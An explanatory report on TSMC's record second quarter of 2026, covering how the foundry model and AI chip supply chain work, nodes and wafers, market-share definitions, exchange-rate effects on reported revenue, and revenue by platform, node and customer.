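# TSMC's record second quarter of 2026 and the demand for AI chips

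## How TSMC makes chips for other companies

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, is the world's largest contract manufacturer of chips. It makes most of the advanced processors that train and run AI models, but sells none of them under its own name. In July 2026, TSMC reported revenue of $40.2 billion for April to June, more than in any earlier quarter, and its chief executive said that demand still far exceeded what the company could supply.

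TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It opened in 1987 with a promise never to compete with its customers, and it has never designed or marketed a chip of its own. The promise matters because a customer has to share its design long before the product goes on sale, and would hesitate to give that design to a rival. Intel and Samsung are integrated device manufacturers, meaning they design chips as well as make them, although both also take outside orders. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and its plants had capacity for more than 17 million wafers a year.

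Many of those customers, including Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, are "fabless", which means they design chips but don't own a chip factory (a "fab"). Nvidia says in the *Business* section of its February 2026 annual report that leaving manufacturing to suppliers lets it avoid much of the cost and risk of owning plants and concentrate on design. TSMC takes on that cost and risk. It can do so because it pools demand from hundreds of customers in several industries, so a plant can stay busy when one customer's product sells badly.

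### One order for AI chips

Suppose a cloud company, which rents out computing power from its data centers, wants several thousand more AI accelerators. These are chips built to train or run AI models, and the best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. The cloud company may buy them directly from Nvidia or through a server maker, system integrator or distributor. Either way, Nvidia has to deliver a certain number of chips by a certain date.

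Nvidia then orders wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, from TSMC and Samsung, and buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. When business is growing fast, Nvidia may place non-cancellable orders earlier than it used to and pay premiums or deposits to reserve supply, so it makes much of its commitment well before any chip exists.

A cloud company can also have its own accelerator made, as Google does with its TPU (tensor processing unit). The cloud company decides what the chip should do, and a design partner such as Broadcom or MediaTek helps turn that into a design a foundry can manufacture. The partner often buys the wafers too, so some of the demand attributed to Broadcom comes from cloud companies. This is why Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the research firm IDC, names Broadcom alongside Nvidia and its competitor AMD as customers behind the demand for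 advanced chips. ICTbusiness' *Foundry 2.0 Revenue Rises 23 Percent in 1Q26* forecasts that MediaTek's growing share of the TPU work will become a notable source of wafer demand.

After TSMC makes the processor chips, they are packaged with memory. A processor running an AI model sits idle unless data arrives very quickly, and ordinary memory elsewhere on the circuit board is too slow. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor in the same package. Memory makers ship these stacks to the company that does the packaging. For most large accelerators that is TSMC, which uses a method called CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate) to connect the processor and memory through very dense wiring. Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as ASE and Amkor, also do packaging work. The finished unit is then tested.

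In the last stage, contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test Nvidia's final products. One product in the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia launched in 2024, is a liquid-cooled server system that links 72 GPUs with 36 central processors (CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run a computer's ordinary software). The cloud company installs these systems in a data center and can then rent them out.

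TSMC's revenue comes mainly from chip designers, so it captures only part of what cloud companies spend on AI. The rest goes to memory, server assembly and Nvidia's own profit. A shortage at any one stage holds up the others, because cloud companies can't use a processor that has no memory or hasn't been packaged.

TSMC is also two or more steps away in the supply chain from the companies whose spending drives its sales, so it consults them. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said that TSMC planned its capacity with its "customers' customers", by which he meant mainly the cloud providers, as well as with the firms that place the orders.

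### Wafers and nodes

A wafer is a disc of silicon, 300 millimeters across in TSMC's modern plants, on which the foundry makes many copies of a chip. Machines lay down a thin film of material, project a pattern onto it with light, etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat the process for the next layer. The finished wafer holds billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wiring between them. Machines then cut the wafer into separate chips.

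Foundries plan and sell in wafers, so they usually measure capacity in wafers per month. For example, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC could reach 180,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometer process by early in the fourth quarter of 2026.

The number of chips on a wafer depends mostly on their size. The machines that project the patterns can expose an area of at most about 26 by 33 millimeters at a time, and the chips in the largest accelerators are close to that limit. About 60 of them fit on a wafer, compared with roughly 600 phone processors of 100 square millimeters each. Some of the chips will have defects, and the share that works is called the yield. A foundry with a low yield has far fewer chips to sell from each wafer, which costs the same to process whatever the yield.

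Wafers also take a long time to make. Meishi Journal's *3奈米晶圓廠建廠時程大解密* estimates that a 3-nanometer wafer takes 1,500 to 2,000 steps and three to four months to make from bare silicon. Meishi Journal is a little-known site, so this is a rough guide at best, but it fits the general picture in SemiAnalysis' older article *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments*, which explains that newer processes need many more steps and that 3-nanometer wafers therefore have long production times. The estimate leaves out packaging and testing, so an order for accelerators takes longer than three or four months even if TSMC can start on it immediately. The 3-nanometer wafers TSMC shipped between April and June 2026 probably entered its plants between about December and March.

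"3-nanometer" is the name of a node, or generation of manufacturing process. TSMC's recent nodes are 7-, 5-, 3- and 2-nanometer, also called N7, N5, N3 and N2. The numbers once referred to a length on the chip but no longer do, so one company's "2-nanometer" node may not match another's. Each node is also a family of processes. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use N4, which TSMC describes as an enhanced version of N5. In its quarterly results, TSMC (2026) calls every node from 7 nanometers down "advanced technologies." The "leading edge" is a narrower group that changes over time, and in 2026 it is mainly N3 and N2.

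A newer node packs more transistors into the same area, and each needs less energy to switch. Some new nodes also change the transistor's shape. Up to N3, TSMC used a design called FinFET, in which the part that controls the current wraps around three sides of a thin upright fin. In N2, that part completely surrounds a stack of flat sheets, which gives better control and lets less current leak when the transistor is off.

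TSMC plans to bring its A14 node into volume production in 2028. Compared with N2, it expects A14 chips to run 10 to 15 percent faster on the same power, or to use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed, with close to 20 percent more circuitry in a given area. A designer can choose the extra speed, the power saving, or some of each, but not both in full. For AI data centers, the power saving often matters more because a site's electricity supply is limited. If each chip draws 25 to 30 percent less power, the same supply can run 33 to 43 percent more chips, not counting the power used by cooling and other equipment. The A14 figures are TSMC's targets for a process it has not yet put into production, and actual products will vary.

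Wei said that developing a node like A14, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years. He said that chip designers also need about five years to learn a foundry's technology, try it out on test chips and agree on capacity before they can use its process. Wei has an obvious interest in telling customers that leaving is hard, but rival foundries face the same long development times.

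### How much of the market TSMC has

TSMC's market share depends a good deal on how the market is defined. The narrow definition counts only revenue from making chips for other companies. By that definition, Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 73 percent in the second, with Samsung second at 6 percent. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5 percent for the second quarter, a record according to Focus Taiwan. If TSMC's $40.2 billion in revenue is 72.5 percent of the market, the whole market is about $55 billion, which is consistent with the $53.5 billion TrendForce reports for the ten largest foundries.

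TSMC prefers to measure its share of a much wider market, which it calls Foundry 2.0. This adds packaging, testing and the making of masks (the plates that carry the patterns for each layer). It also includes every integrated device manufacturer outside the memory business, so the processors Intel makes for itself count too. Counterpoint Research's *Global Foundry Revenue Rises* (2026) uses much the same definition. By this definition TSMC had 40 percent of a $305 billion market in 2025, up from 34 percent the year before, and Zeng expected 44 percent in 2026. TSMC argues that the wider market better reflects the business it could win, which is reasonable now that packaging matters so much, though it also makes the company look much less dominant.

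Neither measure is much help in estimating TSMC's share of leading-edge production, which supplies AI accelerators and the best phone processors. Good numbers for that share are scarce. GlobeChart's *Semiconductors*, a page of statistics with 2026 estimates, puts it at over 90 percent of logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 5 nanometers and below. But the page cites no source, and it puts TSMC's share of the ordinary foundry market at 61 percent, far below the figures from both TrendForce and Counterpoint. The 90 percent figure may be about right, but it is weak evidence on its own.

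TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, by a wide margin, but it isn't always the first to bring a new node to market. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* found no other foundry with competitive volume at equivalent nodes. However, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights did not expect TSMC's first until the third quarter.

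### How TSMC reports its results

Companies listed on the Taiwanese stock exchange must publish their sales every month. They do so around the 10th, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. The monthly figures are provisional and cover only revenue, not costs or profit. Three months' figures add up to a quarter's revenue, so TechSpot could publish *TSMC posts blowout $39 billion quarter, raising the same old AI question* (2026) on July 13, three days before TSMC presented its full results.

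Those quarterly results add costs and profit. They also divide revenue by node and by "platform", TSMC's word for the type of product a chip goes into. AI accelerators belong to the high-performance computing (HPC) platform, which also includes personal computer processors, consumer graphics chips, server processors and networking chips, so growth in HPC is only an indirect sign of AI demand.

TSMC publishes guidance with each set of results, giving a range for its forecast of the next quarter. For the first quarter of 2026, TSMC (2026) had forecast revenue of $34.6 billion to $35.8 billion and took in $35.9 billion. For the second quarter it forecast $39.0 billion to $40.2 billion, and revenue matched the top of that range. Two quarters are not many, but the results suggest that TSMC forecasts cautiously. TSMC also states an assumed exchange rate in its guidance, because it forecasts revenue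 in US dollars and keeps its accounts in New Taiwan dollars.

The forecasts also cover two margins. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, and operating margin is the share left after research, sales and administration are also paid for. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC's gross margin was 66.2 percent and its operating margin was 58.1 percent. For every $100 of sales, it spent about $34 on manufacturing and about $8 on running and developing the business, which left about $58. Net income, which headlines usually call "profit", is operating profit plus gains or minus losses on investments, minus tax.

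TSMC records its capital expenditure, the money it spends on factories and equipment, as depreciation over the years they are in use, rather than as a cost in the quarter it pays. A plant built in 2026 therefore uses cash immediately but reduces the gross margin only after production begins, and continues to do so for years.

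## Why the revenue was reported as both $39 billion and $40.2 billion

Both figures refer to the same sales. TSMC keeps its accounts in New Taiwan dollars and reported revenue of NT$1,270.38 billion for April to June 2026. On July 13, news outlets converted this to roughly $39.6 billion at about that day's exchange rate, and one headline shortened it to $39 billion. Three days later, TSMC published its own figure of $40.20 billion, which reflects the quarter's average exchange rate. The difference in exchange rates accounts for about half of the $1.2 billion gap, and the headline's rounding down accounts for the other half.

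### How three monthly reports made the quarter

TSMC's reports for April and May 2026 had covered about 65 percent of the quarter's revenue. TSMC (2026) reported the rest on July 13, when it announced June sales of NT$442.68 billion. That was 6.2 percent more than in May, also a record month, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's June sales smash previous monthly record* (2026).

TSMC's June revenue announcement includes revenue for the month, comparisons with May and with June 2025, and the total since January. It doesn't include a quarterly total or any figures in US dollars, so journalists calculated the total and converted it to dollars. Reuters added the three monthly figures and got NT$1.27 trillion, in a story that AsiaOne carried as *TSMC posts record revenue in second quarter on AI demand* (2026). Subtracting the first quarter's NT$1,134.10 billion from the NT$2,404.48 billion for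 January to June gives NT$1,270.38 billion, which matches the total TSMC published on July 16.

The table sets the three months beside the same months of 2025, using TSMC's reports for April, May and June 2025.

| Month | 2025 (NT$ billion) | 2026 (NT$ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 349.57 | 410.73 | +17.5% |
| May | 320.52 | 416.98 | +30.1% |
| June | 263.71 | 442.68 | +67.9% |
| Quarter | 933.79 | 1,270.38 | +36.0% |

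Reuters also reported that the June figure was due on Friday, July 10, but came late because Typhoon Bavi was approaching Taiwan. TSMC's investor calendar, *Upcoming Events* (2026), confirms that the release was postponed because of the July 10 typhoon holiday.

### The exchange rates behind the two dollar figures

One US dollar cost NT$32.088 at noon on July 13, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. dollar down in Taipei trading* (2026). At that rate, the revenue of NT$1,270.38 billion was worth $39.59 billion. At the closing rate of NT$32.170, reported in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. dollar closes lower on Taipei forex market* (2026), it was worth $39.49 billion. The typhoon made almost no difference to the conversion, because the previous close had been NT$32.178.

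TSMC's figure of $40.20 billion implies an exchange rate of about NT$31.60 to the US dollar, the average for the quarter. This is the better rate to use because TSMC sold the chips over those three months and nearly all its customers pay in US dollars. TSMC translates those sales into New Taiwan dollars for its accounts, and only the quarter's average rate converts them back to the original US dollar amount. By mid-July the New Taiwan dollar had weakened by almost 2 percent from that average, so the same NT$1,270.38 billion converted to $600 million to $700 million less. The weaker currency did not change the number of US dollars that TSMC's customers had paid or owed.

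Some of the press figures are inconsistent. Quartz (2026) gave $39.6 billion for the quarter but $13.2 billion for June, which should have been about $13.8 billion at the exchange rate it used for the first half of the year. It also described $39.6 billion as slightly above TSMC's guidance of $39.0 billion to $40.2 billion, when it is exactly the midpoint. The $39 billion in TechSpot's headline seems to be the same estimate with the decimal dropped, since the article's own link includes 39.6.

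A more careful approach on July 13 was to convert the revenue at the exchange rate in TSMC's guidance. In April, TSMC had assumed a rate of NT$31.7 to the dollar for the quarter, which makes NT$1,270.38 billion worth $40.07 billion. Briefing.com's *Taiwan Semi Manufacturing slips despite strong June sales as chip sector de-risks* (2026) put revenue at about $40 billion. TrendForce's *TSMC's June Revenue Hits Record NT$442.7 Billion* (2026) instead converted the guidance into Taiwan dollars, giving a range of NT$1.24 trillion to NT$1.27 trillion, and correctly placed the quarter at the upper end.

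This shortcut worked because the assumed rate was within about 0.3 percent of the actual average. It had failed a year earlier. For the second quarter of 2025, TSMC forecast revenue of $28.4 billion to $29.2 billion, assuming a rate of NT$32.5 to the US dollar. Chen (2025), in *TSMC posts record Q2 revenue despite strong currency headwinds*, converted that forecast to between NT$923 billion and NT$949 billion, which put the actual NT$933.79 billion inside the range. But the New Taiwan dollar had strengthened, and the rate averaged NT$31.05 for the quarter. A week later, TSMC (2025) reported revenue of $30.07 billion, above the top of its forecast.

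### Why growth differs between the two currencies

Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, TSMC's revenue grew 36.0 percent in New Taiwan dollars but 33.7 percent in US dollars. The growth rates differ because TSMC converted each US dollar of sales to NT$31.05 in the first of those quarters and NT$31.60 in the second, an increase of 1.8 percent. Multiplying 1.337 by 1.018 gives 1.36, which matches the 36 percent growth in New Taiwan dollars.

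Chief financial officer Wendell Huang said in TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that every 1 percent rise in the New Taiwan dollar against the US dollar cuts TSMC's reported revenue by 1 percent and lowers its margins by a smaller amount. In that quarter the currency was about 4.4 percent stronger than TSMC had assumed, and revenue in New Taiwan dollars was lower by the same percentage.

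The choice of currency can change whether growth seems to be speeding up or slowing down. TSMC (2026) reported annual growth of 35.1 percent in New Taiwan dollars and 40.6 percent in US dollars for the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, growth rose to 36.0 percent in New Taiwan dollars but slowed to 33.7 percent in US dollars.

The US dollar figures are a better guide to sales because TSMC charges its customers in US dollars. Still, the slowdown doesn't mean that business weakened in the spring of 2026. Revenue in US dollars had jumped 17.8 percent between the first and second quarters of 2025, so the second quarter of 2026 was compared with a much higher base. From the first to the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose 12.0 percent in either currency, as the average exchange rate had hardly changed.

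### Why June's sales rose 67.9 percent

June's year-over-year increase was far larger than April's or May's, mainly because monthly sales had fallen by 24.6 percent between April and June 2025. Each month of the 2026 quarter was therefore compared with a lower figure than the month before. Between April and June 2026, monthly sales rose by 7.8 percent. Sales for April and May 2026 together were up only 23.5 percent on the same two months of 2025.

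June 2025 was an unusually poor month. Sales of NT$263.71 billion were 17.7 percent lower than in May and below the NT$285.96 billion that TSMC (2025) had reported for March. Sales recovered to NT$323.17 billion in July, according to TSMC's report for that month (2025). If June 2025 had matched the average of May and July, the year-on-year rise in June 2026 would have been about 38 percent, close to the figure for the whole quarter. TSMC (2026) reported that sales in July 2026 were 44.7 percent higher than in July 2025, which was a more ordinary month.

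TSMC did not explain the dip in its monthly report. The press usually attributed it to the stronger New Taiwan dollar. TrendForce's *TSMC Revenue Plunges 17.7% MoM in June* (2025) cites investors who told the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, that this was the main reason for the fall from May. Chen reports that the US dollar fell from NT$33.196 on April 1, 2025, to briefly less than NT$29 in early July.

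But if TSMC books each month's sales at roughly that month's exchange rate, the currency probably explains only a few points of the 17.7 percent drop from May to June. Even the entire three-month move would have cut the value of a US dollar sale by only about 13 percent, and much of that move came before June. On May 9, TrendForce's *TSMC's April Sales Hit Record on Tariff Rush* (2025) converted April's sales at about NT$30.1 to the US dollar, and the change from there to NT$29 is less than 4 percent.

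Most of the drop therefore needs another explanation, and early ordering is a likely one. In April 2025 TSMC's sales rose 22.2 percent from March to a record. TrendForce and *TSMC's April revenue jumps 48% on chip rush* (KrASIA, 2025) both attribute the rise to customers securing chips ahead of tariffs. Chen also mentions customers bringing orders forward. Shipping those chips early would have raised sales in April and lowered them in June.

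The Commercial Times also mentioned inventory adjustments at the end of the quarter. This fits with what SemiAnalysis analyst Sravan Kundojjala said, according to Quartz: June's rise from May in 2026 went against the seasonal pattern of the previous four years. Some weakness in June is therefore normal for TSMC. The 67.9 percent figure compares an unusually strong June with an unusually weak one.

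The exchange rate raised June's year-on-year growth in NT dollars, though it explains little of the fall from May. A US dollar was worth roughly NT$29 to NT$30 in June 2025 and about NT$32 a year later. In US dollars, June's growth was probably between 50 and 60 percent. In April the exchange rate lowered growth instead, because a US dollar was worth more in early April 2025 than in April 2026. The quarterly growth rate avoids most of these distortions because early and late orders fall within the same three months.

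### Compared with forecasts and earlier quarters

Revenue was 1.5 percent above the midpoint of TSMC's guidance and 0.4 percent above analysts' expectations, which MarketBeat (2026) put at $40.04 billion. The mid-July conversion made the result look average and seem to miss those expectations.

Reuters avoided the problem by comparing figures in New Taiwan dollars. It cited an LSEG estimate of NT$1.264 trillion, based on forecasts from 20 analysts, and the actual total was 0.5 percent higher. Analysts already knew the April and May figures, so only June's revenue was uncertain. Their estimate implied June revenue of about NT$436 billion. The actual figure was about 1.5 percent higher, so June's 67.9 percent rise was largely expected.

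The next table shows TSMC's revenue since early 2025, taken from its quarterly results and the slides from its *2026 First Quarter Earnings Conference* (2026). The figure for the third quarter of 2025 comes from an investment data site, AllInvestView's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited*.

| Quarter | Revenue (US$ billion) | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 25.53 | – |
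| Q2 2025 | 30.07 | +17.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 33.1 | +10.1% |
| Q4 2025 | 33.73 | +1.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 35.90 | +6.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 40.20 | +12.0% |

Revenue rose 57 percent in five quarters, but unevenly. The $4.3 billion increase in the second quarter of 2026 was the largest since the $4.5 billion increase a year earlier. Growth had almost stopped at the end of 2025, then picked up in each of the next two quarters.

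In April, TSMC forecast that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 would grow 9 to 12 percent from the first quarter. Revenue for the record quarter only reached the top of that range. It had exceeded the top of the forecast range by almost $900 million in the second quarter of 2025, and by about $100 million in both the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

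## Which chips brought in the money

High-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, brought in about $26.5 billion of TSMC's $40.2 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Phone chips brought in about $8.8 billion and everything else about $4.8 billion. Almost all the revenue growth since the first quarter came from TSMC's two newest nodes, 3- and 2-nanometer.

### Revenue by type of product

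TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) gives each platform's share of revenue as a whole percentage. The dollar figures below are those shares multiplied by total revenue, so each could be off by up to $0.2 billion because of rounding.

| Platform | Q2 2025 share | Q1 2026 share | Q2 2026 share | Q2 2026 revenue (US$ billion) | Change from Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | 60% | 61% | 66% | 26.5 | +20% |
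| Smartphones | 27% | 26% | 22% | 8.8 | –4% |
| Internet-connected devices | 5% | 6% | 5% | 2.0 | +4% |
| Cars | 5% | 4% | 4% | 1.6 | +15% |
| Consumer electronics | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.4 | +5% |
| Other | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.8 | +5% |

TSMC reported the growth rates in the last column. Dolphin Research's investor commentary *No 'blowout'; just 'ok.' Can TSM still carry the AI narrative?* (2026) gives a 21 percent rise for HPC and a 5 percent fall for smartphones, which match the rates calculated from the rounded revenue shares.

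HPC revenue rose by about $4.4 billion from the first quarter, slightly more than TSMC's total increase of $4.3 billion. The drop in phone revenue roughly canceled out the gains in the smaller categories. Compared with the second quarter of 2025, HPC revenue was up about 47 percent and accounted for roughly $8.5 billion of TSMC's $10.1 billion total increase. HPC's share of annual revenue had already risen from 51 percent in 2024 to 58 percent in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive.

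### How much of HPC is AI

HPC includes chips for tablets, game consoles and mobile base stations as well as computer and networking chips, according to TSMC's 2025 annual report. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* points out that Apple's Mac processors count as HPC too. A new game console can therefore raise HPC revenue even if AI chip sales don't grow, and TSMC named new consoles and PC upgrades among the reasons that HPC shipments grew in 2025.

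PC chips are unlikely to explain much of the growth in 2026, because TSMC expected PC shipments to fall that year. It expected server shipments to grow by a low-teens percentage because of AI. Wei said on TSMC's July call that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, was reviving demand for CPUs in AI data centers. These CPUs use the same leading-edge nodes as AI accelerators, and TSMC was working with customers to decide how many wafers should go to each.

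TSMC does not publish accelerator revenue in its quarterly results. In January 2026, it told analysts that AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. That would be a little over $20 billion, or just under a third of HPC revenue for the year. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the April call, gives TSMC's forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by a mid- to high-50s percentage a year through 2029.

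Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked in July whether TSMC would update that forecast. Wei replied that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger" but gave no number. He also left open whether CPUs for agentic AI count toward the forecast.

The old forecast allows a rough estimate for 2026. If accelerators were 18 percent of revenue in 2025 and grew 57 percent while total revenue grew 40 percent, their share would rise to about 20 percent. Wei's answer suggests the true share is higher. Even so, accelerators probably brought in far less than the full $26.5 billion in the second quarter.

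### Revenue by node

TSMC reports each node's share of wafer revenue, which excludes packaging and other services. Its quarterly report doesn't give wafer revenue in dollars, so the shares below can't be converted exactly to dollar amounts.

| Node | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Typical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometer | 0% | 0% | 3% | First AI accelerators and phone processors on the node |
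| 3-nanometer | 24% | 25% | 30% | High-end phone processors, newer AI accelerators |
| 5-nanometer, including N4 | 36% | 36% | 33% | Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, phone processors, some car chips |
| 7-nanometer, including N6 | 14% | 13% | 11% | Mid-range phone, wireless and consumer chips |
| 16-nanometer and older | 26% | 26% | 23% | Power, sensor, display and car chips |

Advanced technologies (7 nanometers and smaller) made up 77 percent of wafer revenue, up from 74 percent in both earlier quarters. If wafer revenue grew at the same rate as total revenue, 3-nanometer revenue rose by about a third in one quarter, 5-nanometer revenue rose by about 3 percent, 7-nanometer revenue fell by about 5 percent, and revenue from older nodes was almost flat. Wafers at 3 and 2 nanometers would then account for nearly all of the increase.

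The 3-nanometer node used to depend heavily on phones, so its sales followed the yearly cycle of phone launches. Dolphin Research argues that AI chips moving over from 5-nanometer, including Google's TPU and Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, have filled the gap in the slow months. Other customers use the node for cars, connected devices and HBM base dies, according to AlphaSense. A base die sits at the bottom of a memory stack and controls the memory above it, so TSMC also receives some of the spending on HBM.

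Dolphin Research overstates how far the main customers' AI chips have moved to 3-nanometer. It attributes part of the quarter's HPC growth to Nvidia's Blackwell, which uses N4, a process in the 5-nanometer family, and that family still brought in more revenue than any other. Demand may not be the only reason its share fell, because TSMC was converting some 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer wafers.

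2-nanometer wafers first contributed visibly to revenue in the second quarter, although volume production had started in late 2025. Dolphin Research cites AMD's MI450 accelerator as one chip made on the node and expects some of Apple's and Qualcomm's phone processors to follow. Many more 2-nanometer wafers were probably still in TSMC's plants at the end of June, since inventory rose from 80 to 87 days' worth during the quarter, mainly because of that node. Analysts had expected a faster start. After the results, they cut their revenue forecasts for 2-nanometer and raised those for 3- and 5-nanometer (S&P Global, 2026).

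AI data centers also need chips made on much older processes. Wei said that AI had caused a shortage of power management chips, which regulate the electricity supplied to processors. TSMC makes them on processes such as 90-nanometer and 180-nanometer, so their sales are counted in the "16-nanometer and older" row of the table.

### Why revenue grew faster than wafer shipments

TSMC shipped 4.336 million wafers in the second quarter, 3.9 percent more than in the first. It counts wafers in "12-inch equivalents", converting smaller ones by area. Revenue rose 12.0 percent, so most of the growth came from higher revenue per wafer.

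TSMC does not publish revenue per wafer, but dividing total revenue by wafer shipments gives $9,271, the figure Dolphin Research reports. This is 7.8 percent more than in the first quarter, when the same calculation gives about $8,601. Shipments grew 3.9 percent, and the two increases combined produce the 12 percent growth in revenue. Revenue per wafer therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the growth and the number of wafers for about one-third.

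Year over year, revenue growth came more evenly from shipments and revenue per wafer. Shipments rose 16.6 percent from the second quarter of 2025, and revenue per wafer rose 14.6 percent from about $8,088.

The $9,271 is an average across everything TSMC sells, including wafers for cheap sensors, wafers for AI accelerators, and packaging and other services. It can rise when a larger share of the wafers comes from expensive nodes, even if no customer pays more for the same wafer.

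Suppose a foundry charges $4,000 for an old-node wafer and $20,000 for a new-node wafer (both prices are invented). If 30 of every 100 wafers are new-node, the average price is $8,800. If 33 are, the average is $9,280, an increase of more than 5 percent, although neither price has changed.

TSMC's shipments fell slightly in the fourth quarter of 2025, but its revenue rose 2.0 percent because demand for 3-nanometer wafers pushed up the average selling price, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC shipped 162,000 more wafers than in the first and took in $4.3 billion more. That is about $26,500 for each additional wafer, nearly three times the average revenue per wafer, which is consistent with most of the growth coming from the newest nodes and from packaging.

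TSMC also raised some prices. MacroMicro attributes part of the strong first quarter to price increases for advanced nodes earlier in the year. Those increases help explain why revenue per wafer was higher than in 2025, but they explain less of the rise since the first quarter, because at least some of them were already in effect then.

Dolphin Research also reports, without giving a source, that some customers paid premiums of 50 percent or more for rush orders. If one 3-nanometer wafer in 20 carried a 50 percent premium, TSMC's total revenue would rise by less than 1 percent. Rush orders would have to be far more common to explain a 7.8 percent increase in revenue per wafer.

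Wei said TSMC avoids sudden price increases because its customers could not survive them. Analysts seem to expect that policy to last. S&P Global reports they expected further growth to come mainly from more wafers and fuller plants rather than higher prices.

### Phones and consumer goods

Phone revenue fell 4 percent from the first quarter, the only decline among TSMC's platforms. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC had forecast that smartphone sales would decline in 2026 because of a memory shortage and rising memory prices. It expected consumer electronics to be flat or slightly down, partly for the same reason.

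The AI boom is partly responsible for the memory shortage because memory makers have moved production toward HBM for accelerators, leaving less ordinary memory for phones and PCs. Phone makers have to raise prices, accept lower profits or put less memory in each phone. If they expect to sell fewer phones, they order fewer processors from companies whose chips TSMC makes. AI spending therefore raises TSMC's HPC revenue while holding back some of its other business.

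Wei said on TSMC's July call that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting consumer and other price-sensitive markets, and that TSMC was planning cautiously as a result. TSMC had given a similar warning about component prices in April.

Phone revenue was less weak in the second quarter than the warnings suggest. It was still about 9 percent higher than a year earlier, even though its share of the total had dropped from 27 to 22 percent. Dolphin Research thinks part of the fall from the first quarter was seasonal. Limited capacity could also have contributed, since Culpium describes Apple as having to fight for production at TSMC.

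Revenue from consumer electronics rose 5 percent from the first quarter, and revenue from connected devices rose 4 percent. Across the industry, demand from makers of TVs, PCs and notebooks helped increase shipments of older types of chips, according to TrendForce's second-quarter report, which Focus Taiwan covered. But chip orders come months before the products reach shops, so they can stay strong for a while after consumers start buying less. TSMC also counts PC chips as part of HPC, so growth in AI could hide a fall in PC chip revenue.

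### A few large customers, mostly American

Customers based in North America supplied 78 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter, or about $31.4 billion, up from 76 percent in the first quarter and 75 percent a year earlier. Revenue from China fell over the year from about $2.7 billion to $2.4 billion, and its share of the total fell from 9 to 6 percent. The rest of the Asia-Pacific region accounted for 8 percent, Japan for 4 percent, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together for 4 percent.

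TSMC assigns revenue mainly by the location of a customer's headquarters, so the regional figures don't show where the chips go. Nvidia's orders count as North American even when an Asian company assembles the servers. If Taiwan's MediaTek buys wafers for Google's TPU, that revenue would normally count as Asia-Pacific even though the final buyer is American.

TSMC's 2025 annual report separately lists the two customers that each accounted for at least 10 percent of revenue. "Customer A" supplied 19 percent, or NT$727 billion (about $23 billion), up from 12 percent in 2024. "Customer B" supplied 17 percent, or NT$645 billion, down from 22 percent. Customer A's spending more than doubled, and the increase made up about 41 percent of TSMC's revenue growth in New Taiwan dollars. Customer B's spending rose by only 3 percent.

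TSMC does not name either customer, but Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* identifies Customer A as Nvidia. The best evidence is a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that his company had become TSMC's largest customer. The remark appears in a Taiwan News article, reposted on the SemiWiki forum by user nl (2026), that also names Apple as the customer Nvidia overtook.

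If Customer A is Nvidia, it supplied about as much of TSMC's 2025 revenue as TSMC attributed to all AI accelerators, including AMD's and Google's. In that case, Nvidia must also buy a lot of chips that TSMC doesn't count as accelerators, such as networking chips and gaming graphics chips.

On the July call, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked Wei about the risk of depending on a few customers. Fontanelli thought the top five were becoming a larger part of TSMC's business than ever before. Wei said this was "not our concern". He said he was happy to see large customers grow, and that the AI industry also had many new companies, some growing very fast.

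TSMC's figures partly support both men. According to its 2024 annual report, TSMC's ten largest customers supplied 68 percent of revenue in 2022, 70 percent in 2023 and 76 percent in 2024. But the largest customer supplied 22 to 25 percent in each of those years, more than Customer A's 19 percent in 2025. The combined share of the two largest customers rose only from 34 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025, although Asia Business Daily reports a projection that Nvidia and Apple will together reach 40 percent.

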